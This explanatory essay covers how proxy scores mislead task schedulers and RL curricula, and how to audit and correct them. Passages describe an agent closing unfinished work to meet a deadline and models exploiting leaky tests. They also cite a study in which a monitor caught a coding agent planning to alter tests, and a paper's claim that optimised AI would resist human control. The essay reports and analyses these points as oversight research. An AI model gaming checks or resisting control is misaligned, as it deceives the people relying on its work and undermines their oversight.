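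Extra attempts take computing time, so many systems predict the pass rate from a problem's history instead. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) points out that on a large dataset the model may have improved a great deal since it last saw a problem, which makes the old estimate out of date. For example, a problem with a recorded pass rate of 0.5 may now be easy.

Even an exact pass rate doesn't measure what the model learns from a problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that problems of similar difficulty can affect training very differently. A problem the model fails half the time because of careless arithmetic has the same score as one it fails equally often because it requires a new method of proof.

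A learning system can starve the hardest problems of practice. Their score stays at zero until the model solves them once, which may never happen if the system keeps choosing others. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that many problems still earned no reward after a full pass of GRPO through the data. Choosing easier problems avoids wasted attempts, but the problems left behind may include the ones the developer most wants the model to solve. Those harder problems will become useful for training only if practice on other problems carries over to them.

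### A faulty checker gets the top score

If a checker ignores the answers and accepts half of them at random, every problem has a pass rate of 0.5. Each problem's learnability is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible score. 99.2 percent of groups of eight attempts produce a signal, but that signal is pure noise, as with the television in the maze.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 problems, and 50 of them have a faulty checker that keeps their pass rate at 0.5 however much the model learns. The model always or never solves 700 of the others, and the pass rates of the remaining 250 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the system knows all the pass rates exactly and picks the 100 problems closest to 0.5, it picks all 50 faulty problems and 50 sound ones with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6. The faulty problems then make up half of the practice, though they are only 5 percent of the pool. If the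 system estimates each rate from eight attempts, about 30 of the 100 are faulty on average. Their share may rise over time, because the sound problems drop out as the model masters them and the faulty ones remain.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) relates the effect of training on such problems to *J*, the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts half of all answers at random has a *J* of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If *J* is above zero, the checker's errors mostly slow learning down. If *J* is zero or negative, more training doesn't help and may make the model worse.

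Milder random errors do less harm to training. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that if a checker reverses its verdict at random, the comparison within each group largely cancels the effect on the expected update. That comparison doesn't correct the choice of problems in the same way. Suppose the checker reverses 30 percent of its verdicts. A problem the model never solves then has an apparent pass rate of 0.3, and one it always solves has an apparent pass rate of 0.7. Both score 0.21, while a problem it solves half the time scores 0.25. With eight attempts per problem, random variation would hide most of that difference.

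Real checkers usually fail in systematic ways. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, found that rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer in mathematics but reject 7 to 14 percent of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65 percent of correct answers, often because of wording or notation. These rejections can make a question the model has mastered look ideal for practice. For example, if the checker accepts "0.5" but not "one half", and the model writes each equally often, the pass rate is 0.5, even though the model can learn only how to write the number.

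Checkers also accept wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested one that allowed a fixed percentage of error, so it never accepted an answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000 but always did when the number was larger. For programming tasks, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the tasks examined had tests that accepted a wrong change to the code. The model can learn errors like these because they follow a pattern. Suppose half of its attempts at a task produce a wrong change that the tests accept. The task gets the top score, the model practises the wrong change until it always passes, and the score then falls as if the model had mastered the task.

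### Can a model judge what is worth learning?

A task can be learnable without being worth learning. A game could generate any number of levels that an agent solves half the time but that differ only in how many apples it has to collect. *OMNI* (2023) proposes asking a language model which learnable tasks are interesting. It is hard to write a formula for "interesting", but people have written a great deal about what interests them, and language models have learned from that text.

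In a later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model invents new tasks and writes the code for their environments. It can't consider the whole archive of earlier tasks at once, so a further step compares each new task with the most similar archived ones. A model then judges whether the new task is novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. *OMNI-EPIC* argues that judging a finished idea is often easier than producing a good one.

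Having a model judge tasks by their descriptions can correct errors that formulas based on the agent's results can't. A model that reads "watch a screen of random static" can probably tell that the task teaches nothing, whatever the prediction error is. But the goal is still future ability, and the judge's opinion is another proxy for it. The judge may prefer tasks that sound original to plain ones that teach more. If similar models invent and judge the tasks, they are likely to make the same mistakes. A system that generates many tasks and keeps those the judge likes will also tend to collect the ones the judge overrates. Such errors are harder to find in a judge than in a formula, just as an orchestrator without a written rule is hard to check.

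Filtering tasks by both pass rate and a judge would catch some mistakes that either would miss alone. The pass rate filter removes interesting tasks that the agent can't yet do, and the judge removes pointless tasks that the agent sometimes completes. But a well-written problem whose checker accepts answers at random could still get through both filters, because its description looks interesting and its pass rate looks ideal.

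## How can designers tell that a queue is serving the wrong work?

Designers can compare a priority rule's scores with what the tasks turned out to be worth, but this check can miss valuable work that the rule ranks too low, because the records mostly cover tasks that scored high enough to get done. If a rule wrongly puts database work at the bottom of a busy queue, nobody does that work, so the records contain no evidence that it deserved a higher score.

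Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels problem* in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label here is the known outcome of a case. Courts, for example, learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. The medical version, verification bias, arises when only some patients get the examination that would settle whether they have a disease. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), researchers were writing about it by 1983. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a range of models would accept only one kind of case, and every accepted case has the same outcome. Collecting more of that data teaches the designer nothing about the rejected cases.

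The problem is worse when a system learns from its own results. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a model that uses little compute predicts the value of each possible action, a model that uses more compute carries out only the promising ones, and the first model learns from the results. If the first model underrates some kind of task, the system may never try it, and so never get a result that corrects the mistake. Wang and colleagues consider this the most consequential technical limitation of their design.

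Old records can put limits on how well a different rule would have done. Suppose the current rule did 100 tasks out of 1,000, and 65 of them proved worthwhile. A proposed rule would also have done 100 tasks, including 70 that the current rule did. If 49 of those 70 proved worthwhile, the proposed rule's total is somewhere between 49 and 79, because the other 30 tasks were never done. The current rule's 65 falls within that range, so the records can't show which rule is better. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the width of the range is proportional to the share of cases that only the new system would have accepted. He met the problem as a student while advising a company that made very small loans. He could check a model against repayments if it was stricter than the loan officers, but there were no repayments for loans the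 officers had refused.

Unserved tasks sometimes leave evidence. A company can check whether customers with unrepaired faults have since left. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) similarly follows the market after an automated trading program turns down a trade. But how the market moved without the trade isn't the same as what the trade would have earned, and some customers would have left even if the agent had repaired their faults.

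### Do equal scores mean equal worth?

The best-known check of this kind comes from American health care. Health systems there run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, they use commercial software to rank patients by a risk score. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used product using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

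The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and the proxy was predicted medical spending in the following year. The score predicted spending well for both groups. Among the top 5 percent, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A designer who checked the score only against spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The scores predicted spending accurately but were too low to reflect how ill Black patients were, because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on them than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer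 and colleagues mention several possible causes of this spending gap, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

To see how much this affected selection, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those picked automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

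They then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on patients they had held back. The table describes the top 3 percent of patients according to each model.

| What the model predicts | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
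| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models do reasonably well on all three outcomes, so overall accuracy gives little reason to prefer one. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Designers therefore have to examine each group separately and compare patients with the same score.

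The doctors at the end of the process corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mix of health and spending, instead of spending alone, reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer then started working on a better version of the algorithm.

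Selective labels were a smaller problem here than in most queues, because the hospital kept health records on patients whether or not they joined the programme. A software company could measure outcomes only for finished tasks. It could group those tasks by kind and score, then compare, for example, how many hours a database task and a login repair saved customers when both had scored between 60 and 70.

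Noise can also cause a gap at equal scores, so a gap doesn't always mean that the proxy is wrong. In the earlier example, a score of 2.12 meant an expected worth of 1.70 for the well-measured tasks and 0.42 for the badly measured ones. But a gap caused by noise changes direction below the average. At a score of −2.12, the expected worth is −1.70 for the well-measured tasks and −0.42 for the badly measured ones, so the badly measured tasks are worth more. If one kind of task is worth more at every score, as Black patients were sicker at every score, the scores are probably biased against it.

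The outcome used for the check may also be a proxy with the same flaw. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a model of stroke risk in which colonoscopies and accidental injuries were among the best predictors. The records showed only who had been diagnosed with stroke, so the model mostly identified people who went to the doctor often. Counts of chronic conditions also depend on visits to the doctor, and the Black patients in the 2019 study had fewer ordinary outpatient visits, so the true gap in health may have been larger than measured. The study also kept the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. If that is wrong, even a perfect ranking by illness would pick the wrong people.

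### Doing a few tasks at random

A common remedy for unrepresentative data is to give more weight to the finished tasks that most resemble the unfinished ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such methods often fail with selective labels, even if the records include everything that influenced the decisions. If the scheduler never does a certain kind of task, there are no finished examples to weight. The surest way to get some is to do a few tasks regardless of their scores.

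Suppose 1,000 tasks are waiting. The scheduler always does the top 100 and gives each of the other 900 a 5 percent chance, so it does about 45 of them. The top 100 turn out to be worth 3 each on average, and the 45 are worth 1 each. The plain average over the 145 finished tasks is 2.4, which is far too high for the queue as a whole. A correct estimate divides the worth of each finished task by the probability that the scheduler would do it:

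estimated total worth = sum over finished tasks of (worth / probability of service)

The top tasks contribute 300/1 = 300 and the others 45/0.05 = 900, for a total of 1,200, or 1.2 per task. Each randomly chosen task represents itself and nineteen others. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from a 1952 paper. The estimator is right on average because a task of worth *y* that the scheduler does with probability *p* adds *y*/*p* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is *y*.

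Designers can use the same records to test an untried rule by including only the tasks that rule would have chosen. But in the earlier comparison of two rules, a 5 percent chance would reveal the outcome of only one or two of the 30 disputed tasks, so the company would have to combine many such batches.

Wang and colleagues point out that every task needs some chance of selection, so it isn't enough to add randomness among the tasks that already pass the cut-off. They add that the audit rate must not depend on the scores. They don't know how high the rate has to be for a learning system whose choices and incoming tasks keep changing, and they say this problem needs theory more than any other their design raises.

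For a fixed rule, ordinary statistics gives a sample size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

tasks. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, that is about 175 in each group, and for half that difference it is about 700. If one group consists of top-ranked tasks, which the system does anyway, there may be thousands of them, and then about 88 random tasks are enough. An agent that does twelve tasks a day and gives one place to a random task would need about three months. Checking several kinds of task separately would take that many random tasks of each kind.

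Serving a few tasks at random lowers the average worth of the work only slightly, because they replace the lowest-scoring tasks that would otherwise have been served. In the first example with noisy scores, the tasks served had an average worth of 1.24. If a twentieth of the places went to random tasks from the rest of the queue, the average would fall to about 1.19, a drop of 4 percent.

A small random sample can easily miss rare disasters. If one neglected task in 200 would do extreme harm if delayed, a sample of 175 has a 42 percent chance of containing none of them. If the sample does contain one, a single task worth 50 would add 50/0.05 = 1,000 to the total of 1,200 above. *Hidden Tails* (2026) starts from the range of risks that selected outcomes leave possible and works out where further outcomes would narrow that range most for their cost. A company might therefore inspect a larger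 share of its neglected security reports than of its neglected spelling mistakes, as long as it fixed both inspection rates in advance and divided each result by the rate for its category.

The audit also relies on two assumptions from the framework D'Amour discusses. The first is that a task's outcome depends only on whether the system does the task, not on how the task was chosen. This fails if the agent knows which tasks are part of the audit and takes more care over them. The second is that a task's outcome doesn't depend on decisions about other tasks. This fails if a randomly chosen repair only works once another repair is finished.

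It is also much easier to do a random unimportant task early than to delay a random urgent one, because nobody should leave a security hole open for a week to find out how much harm the delay does. Designers can therefore use random service to show that a queue neglects valuable work, but not to check whether the tasks at the top were as urgent as their scores implied.

Sometimes a system already has enough randomness to estimate missing outcomes. New York City assigns bail cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. If one judge released nearly everybody, researchers could learn from that judge's cases how nearly all defendants behave after release. No judge does, but researchers can use the differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) did this in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms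 in Selected Data*, and their algorithms were both more accurate and free of the discrimination the researchers had set out to remove. *The Selective Labels Problem* also relies on differences between decision-makers. A company could do the same if it assigns tasks at random to several orchestrators and some of them accept more kinds of work than others.

### Clusters just inside a limit

If a score or target has a fixed limit, people have a reason to end up just on the right side of it. In the 2000s, England's health service had a target of four hours for the longest wait in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky summarise Bevan and Hood (2006), who compared the gaming of such targets with the behaviour of Soviet industrial managers. Those managers beat the plan by a little but never by a lot, presumably because a great success would raise the next target. Results clustered around the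 target, and work that the plan didn't measure suffered.

Crowding just before a deadline is easy to look for in a list of closing times. Suppose an agent has to close every fault report within four hours. In successive ten-minute intervals it closes 44, 42, 40 and 38 reports, then 110 in the last ten minutes before the limit and 6 in the ten minutes after it. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have closed about 36 and 34 in the last two intervals, so it closed 74 more than expected before the limit and only 28 fewer just after it. The other 46 would otherwise have closed more than ten minutes after the limit, unless the agent closed them without finishing the work.

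The spike alone doesn't show whether the agent closed unfinished reports or simply finished them sooner, which is what the limit is for. If customers reopen 30 percent of the reports closed in the last ten minutes before the limit and 5 percent of the rest, the agent is probably closing unfinished work. A spike at four hours may also have nothing to do with the limit, since people like to estimate in round numbers. Moving the limit to five hours would help to check this, because a spike caused by the limit should move with it.

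The same test works for priority scores. If only tasks with at least 50 points get done, and people give unusually many requests scores between 50 and 52, they have probably learned the cut-off. A spike in tickets closed at exactly thirty days would reveal a clean-up script like the one that defeated the ageing rule. But if everybody exaggerates by about a fifth, all the scores rise and no spike appears.

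A test like this could also miss much of what the English hospitals did. Some made patients wait in queues of ambulances, and that time would go unrecorded if the clock started only at the door. Others cancelled planned operations to move staff to the emergency department, which did shorten waits there but harmed the patients waiting for operations. A separate patient survey exposed the problem. Only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had waited less than four hours, compared with 90 percent in the official figures. Patients may misremember or count from a different moment, so the gap of 21 percentage points doesn't measure gaming exactly, but it is large enough to justify checking how the hospitals recorded their waits.

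### Waits, reopened tasks and inflated labels

Designers can learn a lot from figures the queue already produces, but some of the most common ones leave out the tasks that matter. The average wait, for example, usually covers only finished tasks. If 90 housekeeping tasks have finished after waiting an hour each and another 10 have been waiting for 200 hours, the average is one hour. Designers should therefore also check the age of the tasks still in the queue, separately for each class, which Dhanyamraju and colleagues did not do in their SAP tests.

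Designers can also check reported waiting times with Little's law, a result from queueing theory. It states that in a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, the average number of tasks waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. If five housekeeping tasks arrive each day and about a hundred are usually waiting, the average wait is about 20 days. If the company's dashboard shows two days, it is leaving some tasks out. The formula doesn't apply if the number waiting keeps growing, but that growth is itself a sign that the system isn't keeping up.

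Waiting times show which tasks the rule neglects, but a long wait isn't a mistake if the task is worth little, so the designer also needs outcomes to judge whether the neglect is justified. Comparing only finished tasks can be misleading here too. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a system trained to make groups look equal among accepted cases can learn to accept similar cases from each group, while the difference between the whole groups remains. For example, a scheduler might show equal results for large and small customers because the only requests it picks from small customers are those that resemble large customers' requests.

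A reopened task is evidence that the agent closed it too early. A rising reopening rate in one kind of work is a good reason to check that work by hand. But customers reopen a ticket only if they notice the fault and think it worth complaining about.

Priority inflation shows up as a growing share of tasks marked "high". Suppose the share rises from 10 to 30 percent in a year. People may be exaggerating, or the product may have more serious faults. The designer can tell which by checking the average harm that high-priority tasks were causing. If the average has fallen from 40 an hour to 15, the label has lost some of its meaning. If it is still 40, there is more urgent work and the company may need more capacity.

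Reading the tasks at the very top of the list is also a good way to catch extreme errors, and it takes only a few minutes. Lenat's group found out about EURISKO's H59 only because its score was almost perfect. But this check wouldn't reveal valuable tasks stuck at the bottom.

### Checking one measure against another

Designers can learn more from a measure by checking it against a related one. If the number of repairs an agent finishes rises by half, the number of customers reporting the same faults again should stay flat or fall. If repeat reports also rise by half, the agent may be doing more repairs without doing them any better.

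Jarmak recommends tracking the relation between the two measures, because a proxy can keep rising after quality has started to fall. She cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2022), who used one reward model to train and select model outputs and a second, standing in for true quality, to judge them. Both scores rose at first, but then the second fell while the first kept rising. Someone who compared only the start and end could have missed the turning point. The second score also came from a model, so the experiment shows the pattern but not when it would appear in a company's queue.

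To track the relation over time, Jarmak suggests fixing a varied sample of tasks, having experts judge the results independently, and repeating the same procedure for each new version of the system. The designer should choose the statistic in advance to avoid the temptation to try others until the relation looks stable. Someone should also periodically check that the sample still resembles current work.

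Checking a score on a fixed sample of tasks, rather than on finished tasks, keeps changes in selection from distorting the result. In the earlier example where a score is half noise, its correlation with true worth is 0.71 across the whole queue, but 0.38 among the top-scoring tenth of tasks and 0.30 among the top hundredth. If load rises and the system can do a smaller share of its tasks, the correlation among finished tasks falls even though the score is as good as before, and a designer might replace the score needlessly.

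The measured correlation also varies more by chance when the sample is small. With 50 tasks and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.39 to 0.75, so a fall to 0.5 next month may be due to chance. With 400 tasks, the interval is 0.53 to 0.66.

Jarmak has built a check like this for a system that evaluates code migrations. It compares the evaluator's scores with whether accepted changes are still in place after 30 days, and withholds the headline results if the correlation is too low. But it has never run on live data, so there is no evidence yet that it works. The 30-day outcome is also known only for accepted changes, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

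Designers can't tell why the correlation fell from the fall alone. The agent may have found a loophole, the experts may have become stricter, or some outcomes may have gone missing from the records. Jarmak advises against responding by raising the score a task needs, because that selects even more strongly on a measure that may have stopped working.

### Which finished tasks should people check?

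When many agents work at once, people can read only a small part of what they produce. Jarmak recommends sending reviewers some ordinary, unflagged work along with the work an automatic check has flagged, because otherwise they never see the faults that the check misses.

Suppose agents finish 1,000 tasks in a week, the check flags 50, and reviewers have time to read 60. If 2 percent of the 950 unflagged tasks are faulty and reviewers read all 50 flagged tasks and ten others, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the ten is faulty, in which case they will probably conclude that the rest are fine. Reading 20 flagged and 40 unflagged tasks would lower the chance of finding no unflagged faults to 45 percent. But finding no faults in those 40 would still be consistent with a fault rate of 7 percent, or nearly 70 faulty unflagged tasks.

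Reading fewer flagged tasks leaves some suspect tasks unchecked. That makes sense for testing whether the automatic check works, but less sense for catching as many faults as possible this week. A company could read mostly flagged work in normal weeks and set aside one week a month for a larger random sample. When it combines the results, it has to weight the two groups by their real sizes, as it does with randomly served tasks.

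When defects are rare, a strictly proportional sample contains too few of them to measure how well an automatic check finds them. In an illustration by Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a proportional sample of 100 contains about two. The check's measured detection rate is then 50 percent if it misses one and 100 percent if it catches both.

Another model can help choose what people read. Jarmak describes a study by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a model that read a coding agent's written reasoning caught cheating much better than one that saw only the agent's actions. This worked even when the monitoring model was weaker than the agent. The reasoning might include a plan to change a test so that it passes. But an agent can do the wrong work without planning to cheat, and its reasoning will then look honest, so reviewers still need the random sample of ordinary tasks.

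## Which corrections work, against which failure, and at what cost?

A designer who finds a queue serving the wrong work can improve the score or limit its influence on the schedule. Improving the score is usually better when the designer knows what is wrong with it, for example by applying shrinkage when scores are noisy. Limiting its influence also protects against errors that nobody has found yet, but it delays some higher-priority work even when the score is right.

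### Ageing at a fixed rate

Ageing reduces the score's influence, but SAP's version fails under heavy load because it compares a task's age with the mean age of the backlog. An absolute rule limits how long a task can wait by giving every task the same number of points per hour, whatever else is waiting.

Suppose every task gains *r* points an hour. A particular task starts with *b* points, and no task starts with more than *B*. Two waiting tasks gain points at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes. A newcomer can rank above the older task only if it does so on arrival, which becomes impossible after (*B* − *b*)/*r* hours. This gives a limit, in hours of work for a single machine:

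longest wait = work already ahead + higher-ranked work that arrives in the next (*B* − *b*)/*r* hours

For example, suppose housekeeping tasks start at priority 0, urgent tasks start at 10, and ageing adds one point for each hour a task waits. Urgent tasks can then overtake a housekeeping task only if they arrive less than ten hours after it. If 3 hours of work are ahead of the housekeeping task and each hour brings another 0.8 hours of urgent work, it starts after 3 + 8 = 11 hours. Without ageing, it would wait 15 hours, because urgent work that arrived later would also go first. If each hour brought 1.2 hours of urgent work, the task would start after 15 hours with ageing, but would never start without ageing.

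Ageing puts a finite limit on each task's wait, but under permanent overload that limit grows with each new task, because more work is already waiting when it arrives. Urgent tasks then wait longer and longer too. Ageing only spreads the delay more evenly, so the system still needs more capacity or less work.

All classes must also gain points at the same rate. SAP's formula multiplies the age bonus by the base score, so high-priority tasks gain points three times as fast as low-priority ones. Suppose a designer kept the multiplication but replaced the relative bonus with 10 percent of the base score per hour of waiting. After 21 hours, a low-priority task would score 3.1 and rank above a new high-priority task at 3. An hour later, the new task would score 3.3 and the old one 3.2. Adding the bonus to the base score instead of multiplying the two prevents the newer task from overtaking the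 older one.

Ageing eventually puts trivial work ahead of important work. Suppose an old housekeeping task and a security fix each take an hour, with delay costs of 1 and 90. Doing the housekeeping first adds a net 89 to the total delay cost. A designer can exempt emergencies from the rule, but then a steady stream of emergencies can starve everything else. People may also file vague tickets early to build up points before they have real work to put in them.

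### Reserved time and lotteries

A designer can reserve part of the system's time for a class of work instead of raising the priority of old tasks one by one. If housekeeping gets one slot in ten, no error in the scores can starve the whole class. But if urgent work needs 95 percent of the time and gets only 90, its backlog grows by 1.2 hours a day. The scheduler should at least give the reserved time to other work when no housekeeping is waiting. An individual task may still wait forever behind others in its class, so a reserve works best with ageing.

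Jarmak also describes reserving capacity for recovery. When a service partly fails, the agents that rely on it retry their requests, which adds load when capacity has fallen. The reserve, combined with a limit on how much new work the system admits, keeps the retries and the new work from crowding each other out.

In *Lottery Scheduling*, Waldspurger and Weihl (1994) gave each program a number of tickets and drew one at random to decide which program ran next. A program with a tenth of the tickets gets about a tenth of the time. Their prototype for the Mach 3.0 operating system kernel had about as much overhead as the standard scheduler, even without optimisation. Schmidt (2004), in *Review of Waldspurger and Weihl's, "Lottery Scheduling"*, contrasts tickets with priority numbers, which give only coarse control over how much time each program gets.

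A lottery gives each class its share only on average. A class with 10 percent of the tickets has a 90 percent chance of losing any one draw, and a chance of just under 1 percent (0.9^44) of losing 44 in a row. A scheduler that reserved every tenth slot for the class would never make it wait more than nine slots. *Lottery and Stride Scheduling* (Waldspurger, 1995) covers both random and deterministic methods.

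The three tasks used earlier, with delay costs of 40, 3 and 1 an hour, show how much a lottery raises the total delay cost. Suppose each task gets tickets in proportion to its Smith ratio (8, 3 and 1), and the winner of each draw runs to completion.

| Labels | Total delay cost, highest ratio first | Expected delay cost, lottery |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 225 | 236 |
| Costliest task labelled 4 an hour instead of 40 | 285 | 265 |

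The lottery loses about 11 when the labels are right and saves about 20 when the most important label is badly wrong. For these tasks, it is worth using only if that mistake happens more than about a third of the time, so with reasonably good labels, a lottery for every slot loses too much. Using one for a small share of the slots loses much less.

Random draws have two other advantages over a fixed reserve. If every task holds at least one ticket, the scheduler can calculate each task's chance of selection, which it needs to estimate the value of neglected work from the results. Waldspurger and Weihl also let groups of programs issue tickets in their own "currency", which insulates each group from the others. If each agent had its own currency, an agent that split one job into eight would divide its own share without taking time from the others.

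### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting selection pressure directly, using what she called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the choices experienced staff would make. It ranks those actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks among them at random with the same relative probabilities as before. When *q* is 1, it imitates the staff, and as *q* approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

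Suppose the staff choose action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), and the quantilizer chooses it with probability *Q*(*a*). Keeping only the top fraction *q* and scaling its probabilities back up to 1 multiplies each of them by 1/*q*, so *Q*(*a*) is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*. If each action has a hidden cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)/*q* = (1/*q*) × the staff's expected cost

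The designer doesn't need to know what the hidden harms are. Suppose the staff choose a disastrous option once in a thousand times, and it does 5,000 units of harm, so their expected harm is 5. If that option scores highest on the proxy, a maximiser picks it every time, for an expected harm of 5,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks it once in a hundred times, for an expected harm of 50, which is ten times the staff's.

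The worth lost by picking at random from the top-scoring tasks depends on how the scores go wrong. In the earlier queue of twelve hundred tasks, suppose the trusted distribution is a random draw from the queue. With normal errors as large as the real differences in worth, doing the twelve best-scoring tasks gives an average worth of 1.88. Picking twelve at random from the top tenth gives 1.24, a loss of 34 percent. In the earlier case with evenly spread worth and exponential errors, both methods give about 0.90, so the protection from random picking sacrifices little or no worth.

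The bound also weakens when a system makes many choices, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a company suffers serious harm only if all twelve of a day's tasks are new features, and staff who choose each task independently pick a feature one time in ten. They would pick twelve features on one day in a trillion. If features fill the top tenth of the scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks twelve every day. Applying the method to whole days instead of single tasks would restore the bound, but the designer would then need a trusted distribution of daily plans.

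Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that a quantilizer's guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action. If the proxy can underestimate without limit but overestimate only by a limited amount, pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee. For example, the staff's work may be acceptable only because one task in twenty prevents a disaster. If the score puts that task near the bottom, a quantilizer never does it.

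Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and with agents trained to maximise a proxy, in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, which led the maximiser to fall over. In another, a pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three tasks, but only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task (*q* = 0.01) clearly beat imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from a limited number of human demonstrations and only approximated the ideal distribution.

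### Stopping before the proxy turns

A system that improves gradually needs a rule for when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives one for agents trained on a proxy reward. It describes an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. A reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and its direction is the change in behaviour that raises it fastest. The designer doesn't know the true reward's direction but assumes that it lies within an angle *θ* of the proxy's.

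Training can at first move straight in the proxy's direction. Later it reaches limits, since an agent can't spend more than all its time on one action, and has to turn and move along them. If it moves at an angle *φ* from the proxy's direction, each unit of change raises the proxy by cos *φ* times the maximum. In the worst case, the true direction is a further *θ* away, so the true reward starts to fall when *φ* + *θ* exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos *φ* falls below sin *θ*. If *θ* is 30 degrees, the rule therefore stops training when a unit of change raises the proxy by less than half the maximum.

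Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world. In the other four fifths of results, stopping early could only reduce the reward. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

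The rule needs a correct upper limit for the angle *θ*. If the designer's figure is too high, training merely stops too soon, but if it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgement, where available, to estimate the angle.

An orchestrator that keeps adjusting its weights to finish more tasks could use the same warning sign. Suppose its first adjustment moves 5 hours of agents' time to different work and raises the number of finished tasks by ten, while a later one moves 20 hours and raises it by four. The gain per hour moved has dropped from 2 tasks to 0.2. The theorem doesn't give a cut-off without an estimate of *θ*, but a large change in the work that adds few finished tasks is a good reason to check what customers got from the change.

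### Should every system have a limit?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, set either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. The paper reasons that a trained model never exactly optimises its objective, because its capacity, data and training time are limited, and that the objective doesn't fully express what its developer wants. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors showed that whether strong optimisation then does harm depends on the tails of the gap between proxy and goal. Nobody can measure those tails or predict where the proxy will fail, because nobody can write the goal down as a formula.

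Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results about tails are proven only for specific distributions. They think harm is a plausible default because the gap can grow in so many ways, but not knowing the tails doesn't show that they are bad. A more practical objection is that a designer who can't locate the breaking point can't tell where to put the limit. Maier and colleagues also claim that such systems would end up resisting human control. This claim relies on an argument that AI systems with almost any goal will seek to preserve themselves and gain resources. Maier and colleagues cite critics who dispute that argument.

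Their argument is also weaker for an ordinary queue, because a designer who can't write down the goal can often still judge finished work. The designer can increase selection pressure in small steps and audit the results after each one, though this doesn't help if the first serious mistake is permanent.

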